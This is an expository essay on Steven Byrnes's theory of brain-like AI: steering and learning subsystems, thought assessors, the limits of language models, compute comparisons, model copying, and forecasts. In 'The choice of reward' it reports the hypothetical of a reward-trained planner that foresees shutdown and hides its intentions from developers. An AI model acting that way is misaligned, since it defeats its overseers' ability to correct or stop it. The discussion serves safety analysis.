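System M, the controller that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose, uses inborn signals to select what the rest of the system learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has a theory about where the brain produces such signals and how they come to apply to things evolution could not have foreseen, such as a joke or a job title. He expects AI developers to arrive at much the same design, and he thinks it would be far more dangerous than today's language models. Good evidence supports parts of his account of the brain. His view that language models cannot get far beyond human knowledge is harder to reconcile with the mathematics they did in 2026.

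### Learning from scratch

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts "learn from scratch". A system learns from scratch if its output is useless at first and becomes useful only as it changes what it has stored, as in a neural network that starts with random weights. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls this part the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which runs innate reactions and supplies the rewards.

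The learning subsystem has some built-in structure. A programmer has to choose a network's layers, learning rule and loss before it can learn anything, and the genome has to do the equivalent for the cortex. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. Rats that have won more fights act more aggressively, and researchers found cells in the hypothalamus that change with each win. Byrnes compares this to a program that adds one to a counter, which is a much simpler process than learning to recognize a face.

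The earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago, so Byrnes rejects the old idea of a "lizard brain" beneath a newer, rational one. The proportions have changed since then. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. Byrnes concludes that flexible behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. But a bigger cortex would presumably also help an animal whose cortex came with built-in knowledge, so the trend doesn't show that the cortex starts without any.

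### Why the brain sees everything twice

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice run from it without learning to. The steering subsystem detects such threats with its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which works separately from the visual cortex.

Byrnes thinks the brain needs the second system, which some scientists regard as a leftover of evolution. The visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the animal's experience. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away.

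The same problem is harder to solve for human feelings. Adam Marblestone, who sets out the theory in Asterisk, imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no neurons that stand for "scientist" or "admire". Those ideas form in the cortex, and the genome cannot specify where, so the link between them and the shame has to form during the person's life.

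### How laughter becomes attached to a joke

Byrnes proposes that circuits called thought assessors make the connection. They belong to the learning subsystem, probably in and around the striatum, and each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without anyone taking the attack seriously. The process would work as follows:

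1. **An innate trigger.** A circuit in the hypothalamus sets off laughter when it detects slight signs of danger, such as tickling, and no signs of serious trouble. According to Marblestone, researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.
2. **A wide choice of inputs.** The laughter assessor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, which reflect whatever the child is seeing or thinking.
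3. **Correction.** The assessor predicts whether laughter is coming. Connections that help it predict correctly survive, and the others weaken.
4. **Use of the prediction.** Once the assessor is reliable, the steering subsystem can act on its prediction, so a thought can set off laughter without any tickling.

An invented example shows how the correction could work. Suppose a baby's laughter assessor has two inputs, one active when the father is playing and one active whenever the baby is in the living room. The assessor adds up the weights of the active inputs to get its prediction. After each episode, every active weight changes by half the error:

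new *w* = old *w* + 0.5 × (laughter − prediction)

Laughter counts as 1 if the father tickles the baby and 0 if nothing happens.

| Episode | Active inputs | Prediction | Laughter | New weight, father playing | New weight, living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Living room only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Both | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Living room only | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
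| After many more | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assessor eventually responds to play and not to the living room. The baby may then laugh when the father creeps up with his hands out, before he touches anyone. As the child grows, the cortex forms more abstract ideas, such as a friendly insult or a harmless embarrassment, and the assessor learns which of them go with the same mixture of threat and safety.

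In Byrnes's model, when the steering subsystem has direct evidence, such as a tickle or a slap, it sends its own signal and the assessor learns to predict that signal. Without direct evidence, the steering subsystem sends out whatever the assessor predicts. The signal then matches the prediction, and the assessor learns mainly to keep its output steady from one moment to the next, much as in temporal difference learning. A mistaken prediction could therefore last until direct evidence contradicts it.

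Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict goosebumps, tears or flight. In Marblestone's example, some of them would have learned from years of experience to predict an unpleasant reaction to looking foolish in front of a respected person. The steering subsystem can then produce the reaction from the prediction alone.

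A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows that simple innate cues can lead to more abstract ideas. The program started with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. It used these events to learn what hands look like, then used hands to learn how to tell where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing. The program had no thought assessors, so it supports only the general idea of building up from innate cues.

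### Evidence from mice, flies and songbirds

If evolution put its detailed instructions in the steering subsystem and left the cortex to learn, the steering subsystem should need a greater variety of cells. Marblestone reports that Fei Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mice in 2023, with a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. However, these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need varied cells for those jobs whether or not they train the cortex.

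Other experiments have found social drives in the hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard identified neurons there that make isolation unpleasant for a mouse and lead it to seek company. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a different set that combines signals about a mouse's internal state and social contact to control mating. These results are good evidence that the wish for company has an innate basis, but they don't show how such a drive becomes attached to a learned idea, such as belonging to a profession.

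Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind responds to its own combination of the fly's internal states, and somewhat to outside events. It sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Byrnes would expect this layout, in which many training signals each go to a separate learner. But flies and people last shared an ancestor about 700 million years ago, so showing that the human brain has a similar layout requires separate evidence.

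Song learning in birds is the closest match to the theory. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory or further from it. The bird's brain calculates this reward internally, by comparing what it hears with the song it has learned. The corrections are strong when the bird practises alone, but when it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress them and the song stays as it is.

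The theory requires rewards that depend on learned content and on the social situation, and research on birdsong shows that brains can produce them. But evolution may have built a special circuit just for singing. The theory's main claim is that a general type of circuit connects hundreds of innate reactions to whatever ideas an animal learns, and the birdsong research doesn't show that such a circuit exists.

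Marblestone, a supporter, concedes that Byrnes has not fully worked out where the assessors are, what algorithm they use or how particular social instincts arise. Marblestone thinks testing these details would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Researchers could, for example, compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

### Whether evolution trains the cortex before birth

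Many scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind contains specialized modules, which evolution shaped for particular problems. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. In their view, the cortex learns, but it starts with useful settings instead of random ones.

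Byrnes argues that innate circuits outside the cortex could let a foal walk within an hour of birth, so the pretraining view isn't needed to explain this early walking. He says studies of newborn animals generally point to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and cites 1991 work by Morton and Johnson suggesting that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces. Randall O'Reilly, one of the three researchers behind the 1995 theory of fast and slow memory, also thinks the cortex learns from scratch. But Byrnes says most neuroscientists have never considered the hypothesis in this form.

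Both explanations predict that foals will walk, so their walking can't tell us which is right. Better evidence would come from testing whether parts of the cortex respond usefully to things like faces before the animal has had any chance to learn about them.

The answer also affects the case for thought assessors. Byrnes's model needs them because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent which idea. If evolution did assign some neurons to faces or to cheating, the steering subsystem could connect to those directly, and assessors would matter only for newer ideas. An AI that starts with random weights would also lack something that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, though human text and video might be a practical substitute.

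### Why Byrnes expects AI to converge on this design

Byrnes describes the human brain as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. In his account, it learns a world model by prediction, learns from reward which outcomes are good, and uses both to plan. MuZero and LeCun's proposed architecture belong to the same broad family, but Byrnes thinks nobody has yet invented the brain's version.

Byrnes expects convergence mainly because human brains created language, science and a world economy without earlier examples to copy, so an algorithm with that ability exists. He adds an analogy with the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to split a signal into its frequencies. People have invented it independently several times, and he would expect aliens to use it too. There may likewise be one best method of working things out and getting things done. He admits that this is not a strong argument.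 Engineers have already used other methods to produce abilities that once seemed to need a brain, including superhuman play at Go and the proofs of 2026.

Byrnes thinks language models' learning algorithm has to change for AI to reach general intelligence. But someone who accepts his model of the brain could also conclude that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the steering subsystem, in which case developers might reach general intelligence by adding one.

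Byrnes doesn't expect researchers to understand the brain completely before they build AI that works like it. A programmer can train an image classifier without being able to explain its 100 million weights, and Byrnes thinks the brain's learning rules are likewise much simpler than what an adult has learned with them. Many parts of the brain may also be unnecessary for such an AI. He cites a man born without a cerebellum who holds down a job.

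A working system would still need some innate drives, and Byrnes thinks curiosity is probably one of them. Rewards for curiosity helped programs get through Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN scored nothing. But he suspects that curiosity alone would not be enough, since a purely curious learner might spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds. Human babies also seem inclined to pay attention to faces and speech.

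Byrnes expects superintelligence of this kind in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time. The range is his personal judgement and isn't calculated from a model. He bases it partly on how quickly neglected methods have become dominant in the past. Few AI researchers worked on deep learning before 2012, and large language models appeared only around 2018. In a discussion of whether AGI that doesn't come from language models could arrive by 2032, Byrnes called a probability below 0.1% far too confident but would have accepted one below 20%.

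Byrnes also expects little warning. The right approach may already exist in obscurity, and he guesses that superintelligence would follow within two years once such a system used language and solved problems that current models can't. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can't become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily far away, because the timing depends on how much of a new paradigm the field needs. This is a fair reply to people who think the need for a new idea guarantees safety, but it doesn't establish when that idea will arrive.

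### A language model and a shelf of unread textbooks

Byrnes set out his case against language models in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). A longer context window or better notes can help a model keep track of information. In his view, neither can replace building new knowledge, just as no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

Byrnes imagines a developer who removes all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asks it to take the subject further. He predicts that the model would fail, because the subject's ideas depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.

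When a student studies a textbook for weeks, the connections in her brain change, so each chapter makes the next one easier, but a language model's weights stay fixed as it reads. The model produces each token in a single pass through a set number of layers, and within a pass, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. Byrnes argues that the model therefore has to make sense of the textbook from scratch in every pass, with too few layers to get from understanding matrices to understanding eigenvectors.

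Byrnes makes a similar argument about imitating a learner. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to imitate DQN as it improves at Breakout from random play, then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may reproduce play at the skill levels in its training data, but Byrnes doesn't think it would keep improving as DQN would. He thinks the only practical way to get the result of a million learning steps is to carry them out.

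A commenter on the post replied that a model can write down what it works out. Each token it writes returns to the first layer, so 10,000 tokens through 100 layers allow up to a million steps in sequence. But each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so the model has to put its insight into words and then understand those words on the next pass. Byrnes considers such notes just more pages of textbook. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it can use quickly, and that automating AI research might not require concepts as new as linear algebra was to its inventors.

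Another commenter reported a small counterexample. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next, learned to imitate 50 steps of an algorithm that finds which of several slot machines pays best, and then kept learning up to the 100th step. The task is very simple and the network was not a transformer, so we can infer little from this result about whole fields of science.

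### The argument after the proofs of 2026

In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. When a commenter cited a promising mathematical system, he objected that it used the proof checker Lean to tell whether its arguments were valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. Before the autumn, Schneier similarly observed in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that none of the AI results discussed there had needed an extensive new theory.

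Byrnes wrote six months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and seven months before the company published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. These results refute the simple claim that language models cannot get far beyond what people know. They also weaken the objection about Lean, because the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before another model translated it into Lean. Computer-checked proofs may still have played a large part in training.

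The Navier–Stokes project was also a partial version of another of Byrnes's thought experiments. He imagines sealing a data centre full of human-level geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years, and expects them to emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models could do this. OpenAI's agents may have done centuries of work between them, and they showed that notes can support a very long chain of reasoning. But they had access to human knowledge, and they were asked to answer a question that people had written, not to found a new subject.

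Byrnes can therefore still hold a narrower position, that a model with fixed weights could not create a new field and then keep working within it. Proving theorems is an imperfect test of this, because people had already stated the problems in existing concepts. But a proof may need new constructions, and there is no sharp line between a new construction and a new way of thinking. Nature quotes someone comparing one AI proof to an opening nobody had tried because of "human aesthetics and convention". If that is right, a model that learned from human writing can still find ideas that people had ruled out as a matter of taste.

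Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only a by-product. By that standard, even many proofs might achieve little. But the standard is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't limit what a machine can discover.

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, which nobody had run when he proposed it, would test his claim more directly than having a model prove another famous theorem. A cheaper version could leave a smaller branch of mathematics out of the training data, then compare a model that has only its notes with one that also trains on them. The comparison matters because developers can turn a model's discoveries into training data for the next one. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could keep learning new concepts this way, though he told a commenter who pressed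 him on it that time will tell.

### The choice of reward

Byrnes says a learning algorithm has no goals until someone gives it a reward. AlphaZero would have become very good at losing if DeepMind had rewarded losses, and MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes traces people's kindness and sense of fairness to social drives in the steering subsystem, and he argues that intelligence doesn't depend on these drives, since some very capable people seem to lack them. A developer could therefore build the learning subsystem, reward it for profits or inventions, and get a brilliant planner that didn't care whether people lived or died. Developers now correct a bad reward by watching what the program does, switching it off and changing the code. A good enough planner would foresee this and might hide its intentions. Raising the system carefully in a simulation would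 not be enough either, because it would keep learning in the real world.

Byrnes thinks language models behave better mainly because they learned by imitating people. A model trained on human writing can act like a considerate assistant without any innate drive to be considerate. A brain-like system would choose its actions by reward and planning, so it would not inherit this good behaviour. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* warns that such methods, if they work at all, tend to produce callous systems, though it mostly exempts today's language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes is therefore not reassured by how people and language models behave. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%.

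That contrast depends on imitation remaining the main source of a language model's abilities. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* describes reinforcement learning as a "thin layer" on top of imitation. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that reinforcement learning is taking up a growing share of training. The commenter adds that an optimist would expect a system built on human imitation to keep humanlike goals even as it became superintelligent. If the optimist is right, there may be a safer route to superintelligence than the one Byrnes fears. Otherwise, his warning would apply to language models as well.

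## From human-level learning to superintelligence: data, computation and copying

Byrnes and Sutton both believe that brains learn by a better method than current software. One way to check is to compare how much data and computation each needs. Training a leading model now takes several hundred thousand times as many words as a person hears or reads while growing up, and probably hundreds of times as much computation. But a company can run a trained model faster than a person thinks, copy it in minutes and combine what the copies learn. Some researchers expect these advantages to turn a human-level learner into a superintelligence.

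### Words and pictures

A post on an AI forum, *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, assumes that people hear about one word a second for six hours a day. That is 21,600 words a day, 7.9 million a year and 158 million by age 20. Someone who also reads a 60,000-word novel every week from age 8 adds about 37 million, for a total of roughly 200 million.

AI companies rarely publish the equivalent figure for their newest models, so outsiders work it out from the computation. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and use 1.3 trillion of their weights for each token. A standard rule relates the two figures to the amount of text:

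*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights in use and *D* the number of tokens. Each weight needs about two operations per token for the prediction and four more for backpropagation. The rule gives 170 trillion tokens, or about 125 trillion words, which is more than 600,000 times the reader's 200 million. The true figure may be higher. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimates that reinforcement learning may lead companies to train models on 100 times more text than the usual rule for their size recommends.

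Including vision changes the comparison considerably. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each carries 10 bits a second, a rough assumption, both eyes send 2.5 megabytes a second. That adds up to about 1,000 terabytes over the roughly 117,000 hours a person has been awake by the age of 20, compared with roughly 700 terabytes for 170 trillion tokens of text.

People learn language and reasoning from few words, although they take in a lot of data overall. Visual data probably doesn't make up for the small number of words. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about eight times as many hours of video as a 20-year-old has been awake, and it still struggled to grasp a box.

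### How much a brain computes

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), which estimates how much computing power would be enough to do everything a human brain can do. He gives most weight to an estimate based on the number of signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If computing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

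Other methods give other answers, as the table shows.

| Method | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up a simple model of the retina, which detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Imitate every neuron with its own deep network | About 10²¹ |

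Carlsmith thinks that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The minimum could be lower than these estimates, because the brain may compute inefficiently.

A twenty-year upbringing lasts 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second it takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations. The next table divides the computation used to train each of four models by the figure for one upbringing, at the low end, middle and high end of Carlsmith's main range. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The 2026 entry is Nesov's estimate.

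| Model | Operations in training | Upbringings, if the brain does 10¹³ a second | If 10¹⁵ | If 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 48 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79,000 | 790 | 8 |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 210,000 | 2,100 | 21 |

Training leading models has therefore taken more computation than a human brain does while growing up, for any estimate in Carlsmith's main range. If these models still learn some things worse than people do, the likely causes are the learning method and the data, and buying more chips for the same method is an expensive way to make up for either. This conclusion would not hold if the brain did 10²¹ operations a second, because Grok 4's training would then have used less than a thousandth of the computation a brain does while growing up.

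In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly writes that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years. Companies seem mostly to have given them more and better data. Doing so may soon get harder. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the fresh text that would suit their size, and those of 2031 about a fifteenth. Companies can repeat the text they have, but models learn less from each repetition.

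### The electricity bill

Training Grok 4 took about 550 million kilowatt-hours by a rough estimate, more than 150,000 times what a brain uses during a 20-year upbringing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. The estimate for Grok 4 assumes training on H100s, Nvidia chips that perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training takes 350 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's figures for one large data centre work out at 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads.

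The brain uses far less energy than a chip doing the same amount of computation, but the electricity for a human-level program would still be affordable. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 chip does about as much computation as a brain. It uses 80 times as much power, which costs 16 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if a program needed 100 of these chips, the electricity would cost $16 an hour, less than many people earn.

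### Whether evolution counts as training

All these comparisons start at birth and leave out what evolution had already done. If evolution counts as part of the training, childhood is closer to fine-tuning an already trained model, and the brain's way of learning may not be so much better than software's.

However, whatever evolution found has to be passed on through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Nesov estimates that a 2026 model has 10 trillion weights in total, which take up 5,000 gigabytes at half a byte each. The genome is nearly 7,000 times smaller, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. It can contain a learning rule, some innate drives and a plan for the wiring, but far less knowledge than a trained model. Evolution is therefore more like designing a network than training it.

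Evolution's contribution could still take a lot of computation to reproduce, because a short program can take a very long search to find. Oh and colleagues ran a small search of this kind for their learning rule. If developers had to find the brain's design by blind trial and error, as evolution did, they might need vastly more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. They can skip most of that search if they can work out the design from neuroscience or by reasoning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes infers that the core of the design is fairly simple, because little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and one brain design later produced farming, science and computers, which had no direct connection to survival on the savannah.

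### A superintelligence on a gaming card

Byrnes guesses that a system that learned as the brain does could run at human speed on one consumer gaming graphics card. He also guesses that training it from scratch would take at least 1,000 times less computation than training language models took in 2022.

That would be 2 × 10²² operations if measured against GPT-4, or about 3% of the computation in an upbringing at Carlsmith's middle figure. Ten H100s could do this in 23 days at full speed, which is close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. He also suggests that a researcher with one gaming card might need many months. But a card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second would need nearly eight years, so he must be assuming that the computation can be reduced further.

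The claim rests on Byrnes's 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which treats 10¹⁴ operations a second as a cautious upper limit for what such a system needs. A commenter objected that only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, whereas graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. Memory is also a difficulty, because at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100,000 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card of that period holds 24. Byrnes can be right only if a program can do without most of what the synapses store.

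Byrnes thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, which is partly why he expects little warning. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but needed little extra work to go far beyond it. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, and rules for large data centres would do little to stop them.

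The best criticism comes from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* whom others address as Ryan. He expects people to build cruder versions first, which might need 1,000 times more computation than a brain and would run on the huge clusters companies already own. These versions could do much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models and imitation, which would make progress more gradual.

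Ryan uses the comparison with Go to argue against Byrnes. A skilled amateur is about 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above. From AlphaGo Zero's training curves, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation added 2 to 4 standard deviations, so improving from the first level to the second took 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

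Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase takes about two years, a 300-fold increase three and a half, and a 40,000-fold increase between six and seven. But these delays apply only if the first human-level system already uses the largest clusters. If it ran on a gaming graphics card, its owner could rent thousands of times more hardware the same week. So the disagreement is mostly about how efficient that first system will be.

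Byrnes replies that a half-finished copy of the brain's method would not outperform language models at anything, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. Another commenter doubts this because evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. A third answers that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece.

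The history of AI so far supports Ryan's view. Even AlphaZero, Byrnes's own example, used 5,000 chips to generate its games, and programs that needed less computation to train came only later. But no one has yet built a system of the kind Byrnes describes, so that history may not apply to it.

### One learner in every job

In his 2025 post calling for continual learning, Patel also argued that solving it might quickly lead to superintelligence without further discoveries. Copies of one model would take jobs throughout the economy and learn from them as people do, but unlike people, they could then combine what they had learned. A single model would in effect be learning every job at once.

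Ilya Sutskever described something similar on Patel's podcast that November. He imagined a superintelligence as a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet. Its developer would send out copies to become programmers, doctors and so on, and each would learn by trial and error. On this view, a company doesn't have to finish a superintelligence before releasing it.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At Carlsmith's middle figure, it could run about 1.5 million human-level minds at human speed, though his main range gives anywhere from 15,000 to 150 million. Once a model had learned medicine, it could be copied to fill a thousand posts the same day, whereas each new human doctor takes years to train.

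Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. The ring attack that beats one copy of KataGo beats every copy, whereas a thousand people who learned separately would probably not all miss the same thing.

### Combining what the copies learn

OpenAI's agents already pool discoveries by sending messages. To combine skills that are hard to put into words, a developer could merge the copies' weights. The obvious method, averaging them, weakens what each copy learned. Suppose eight copies start with the same weights and learn different jobs. If the copy learning law raises one weight by 0.8 and the others leave it unchanged, the average rises by only 0.1. If the copy learning medicine lowers the same weight by 0.8, the two changes cancel out.

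Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) developed a better method in *TIES-Merging*. It discards each copy's small changes, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. They tested it on eight image-recognition tasks, including road signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
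|---|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One network trained on all eight sets of data | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Specialists merged by the new method | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Specialists merged by simple averaging | 65.8% | 79.6% |

Merging harmed the larger network's performance less, which is encouraging for merging very large models. But training one network on all the data worked much better than merging in both cases. A company would therefore probably do better by collecting the copies' experiences and training a single model on the mixture. DeepMind's A3C learned Atari games in roughly this way, from many copies playing at once. Mixing the jobs together would also help prevent catastrophic forgetting, as replay does.

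This makes Patel's plan more practical, since it could work even if the separate copies never changed their own weights. But hospitals and competing businesses may refuse to send their records to a shared trainer. Pooling also helps most where many copies do similar work. A million copies answering customers' questions can make up for slow learning by supplying a million examples, but a copy designing the only telescope of its kind has to learn from what happens to that one telescope.

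### Waiting for the harvest

Copies that pool their experience face the same delay as Silver and Sutton's health assistant, because running a program faster doesn't make the world respond faster. Suppose copies of a model manage 1,000 vineyards, whose yields normally vary by about 20% from one to the next, and try a new way of pruning in half of them. If it raises yields by 5%, they can detect the difference after one harvest, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 1.3%. A grower with one vineyard couldn't distinguish a 5% gain from normal variation.

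The copies can also test many ideas in the same year. But if each idea builds on the results of the last, they get one round of learning a year, as the grower does, however many copies there are. Pooling would help more in software, where a test takes minutes, than in farming or medicine.

### What more practice buys

The plan also assumes that a system keeps improving as it gains experience. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

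*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computation used so far, *M* is the computation needed to get halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a hypothetical model with *R*₀ = 20%, *A* = 60%, *M* = 10,000 chip-hours and *B* = 1 would reach 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. The first tripling of computation adds 10 percentage points, and the second adds 6.

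Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling on performance, while others only changed how quickly a model approached it. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The curve suggests that more practice with the same model and problems eventually stops improving performance, but it doesn't set a limit for AI in general.

Reinforcement learning needs so much computation partly because a right-or-wrong reward carries little information. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, each result provides about 0.8 bits on average. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits, although each attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Nottingham's *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?* summarizes a reply by the researcher Daniel Paleka that these few bits are more useful than most, because they concern the model's own best attempts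 at the task it will have to do.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, training after the text-prediction stage can improve models a great deal. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's models hardly improved at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all their progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Text prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3, so developers now have two sources of progress.

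Human-level skill is probably not a natural stopping point for AI. AlphaGo Zero passed the best Go players without slowing noticeably, though chess programs took decades to get from amateur to champion. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that an AI could slow down near the human level if it learned mainly from people, since it would run out of teachers. A learner in Patel's plan would have the same problem once it matched its best colleagues, and would then have to learn from real-world results.

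### Dates and doubts

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to forecast when general AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it might need, partly from Carlsmith's work, and how soon developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, judges that she was largely right about the growth of computation but that her main estimate, in the 2050s, was much too late. It put most forecasts at that time, seven months before the Navier–Stokes proof, between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

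Other forecasts extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *Reevaluating AI 2027* (2026), that length rose from 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even without the Mythos result, the trend reaches tasks that take a working month between February and November 2029. But a system that can finish a month's work is not yet a superintelligence, and these tests use tasks whose results someone can check.

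Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn like a person, and then become superhuman, was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. Byrnes gives a similar range, although he thinks language models will never reach that level. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that anyone who expects language models to fall short has no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another commenter replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only just become affordable. In mid-2025 they cost about $200,000 each, and this commenter expected that to fall to about $30,000 within five years, but still gave only a 20% chance of general AI within a decade if progress in language models stalls.

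Some people also expect AI to speed up its own development, but hardware could limit how far this goes. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* expects better software to let existing chips do 10 to 1,000 times as much before further progress requires new hardware. A hundredfold gain within 6 to 12 months, the middle of that range, would match about three years of growth in training computation at the current rate.
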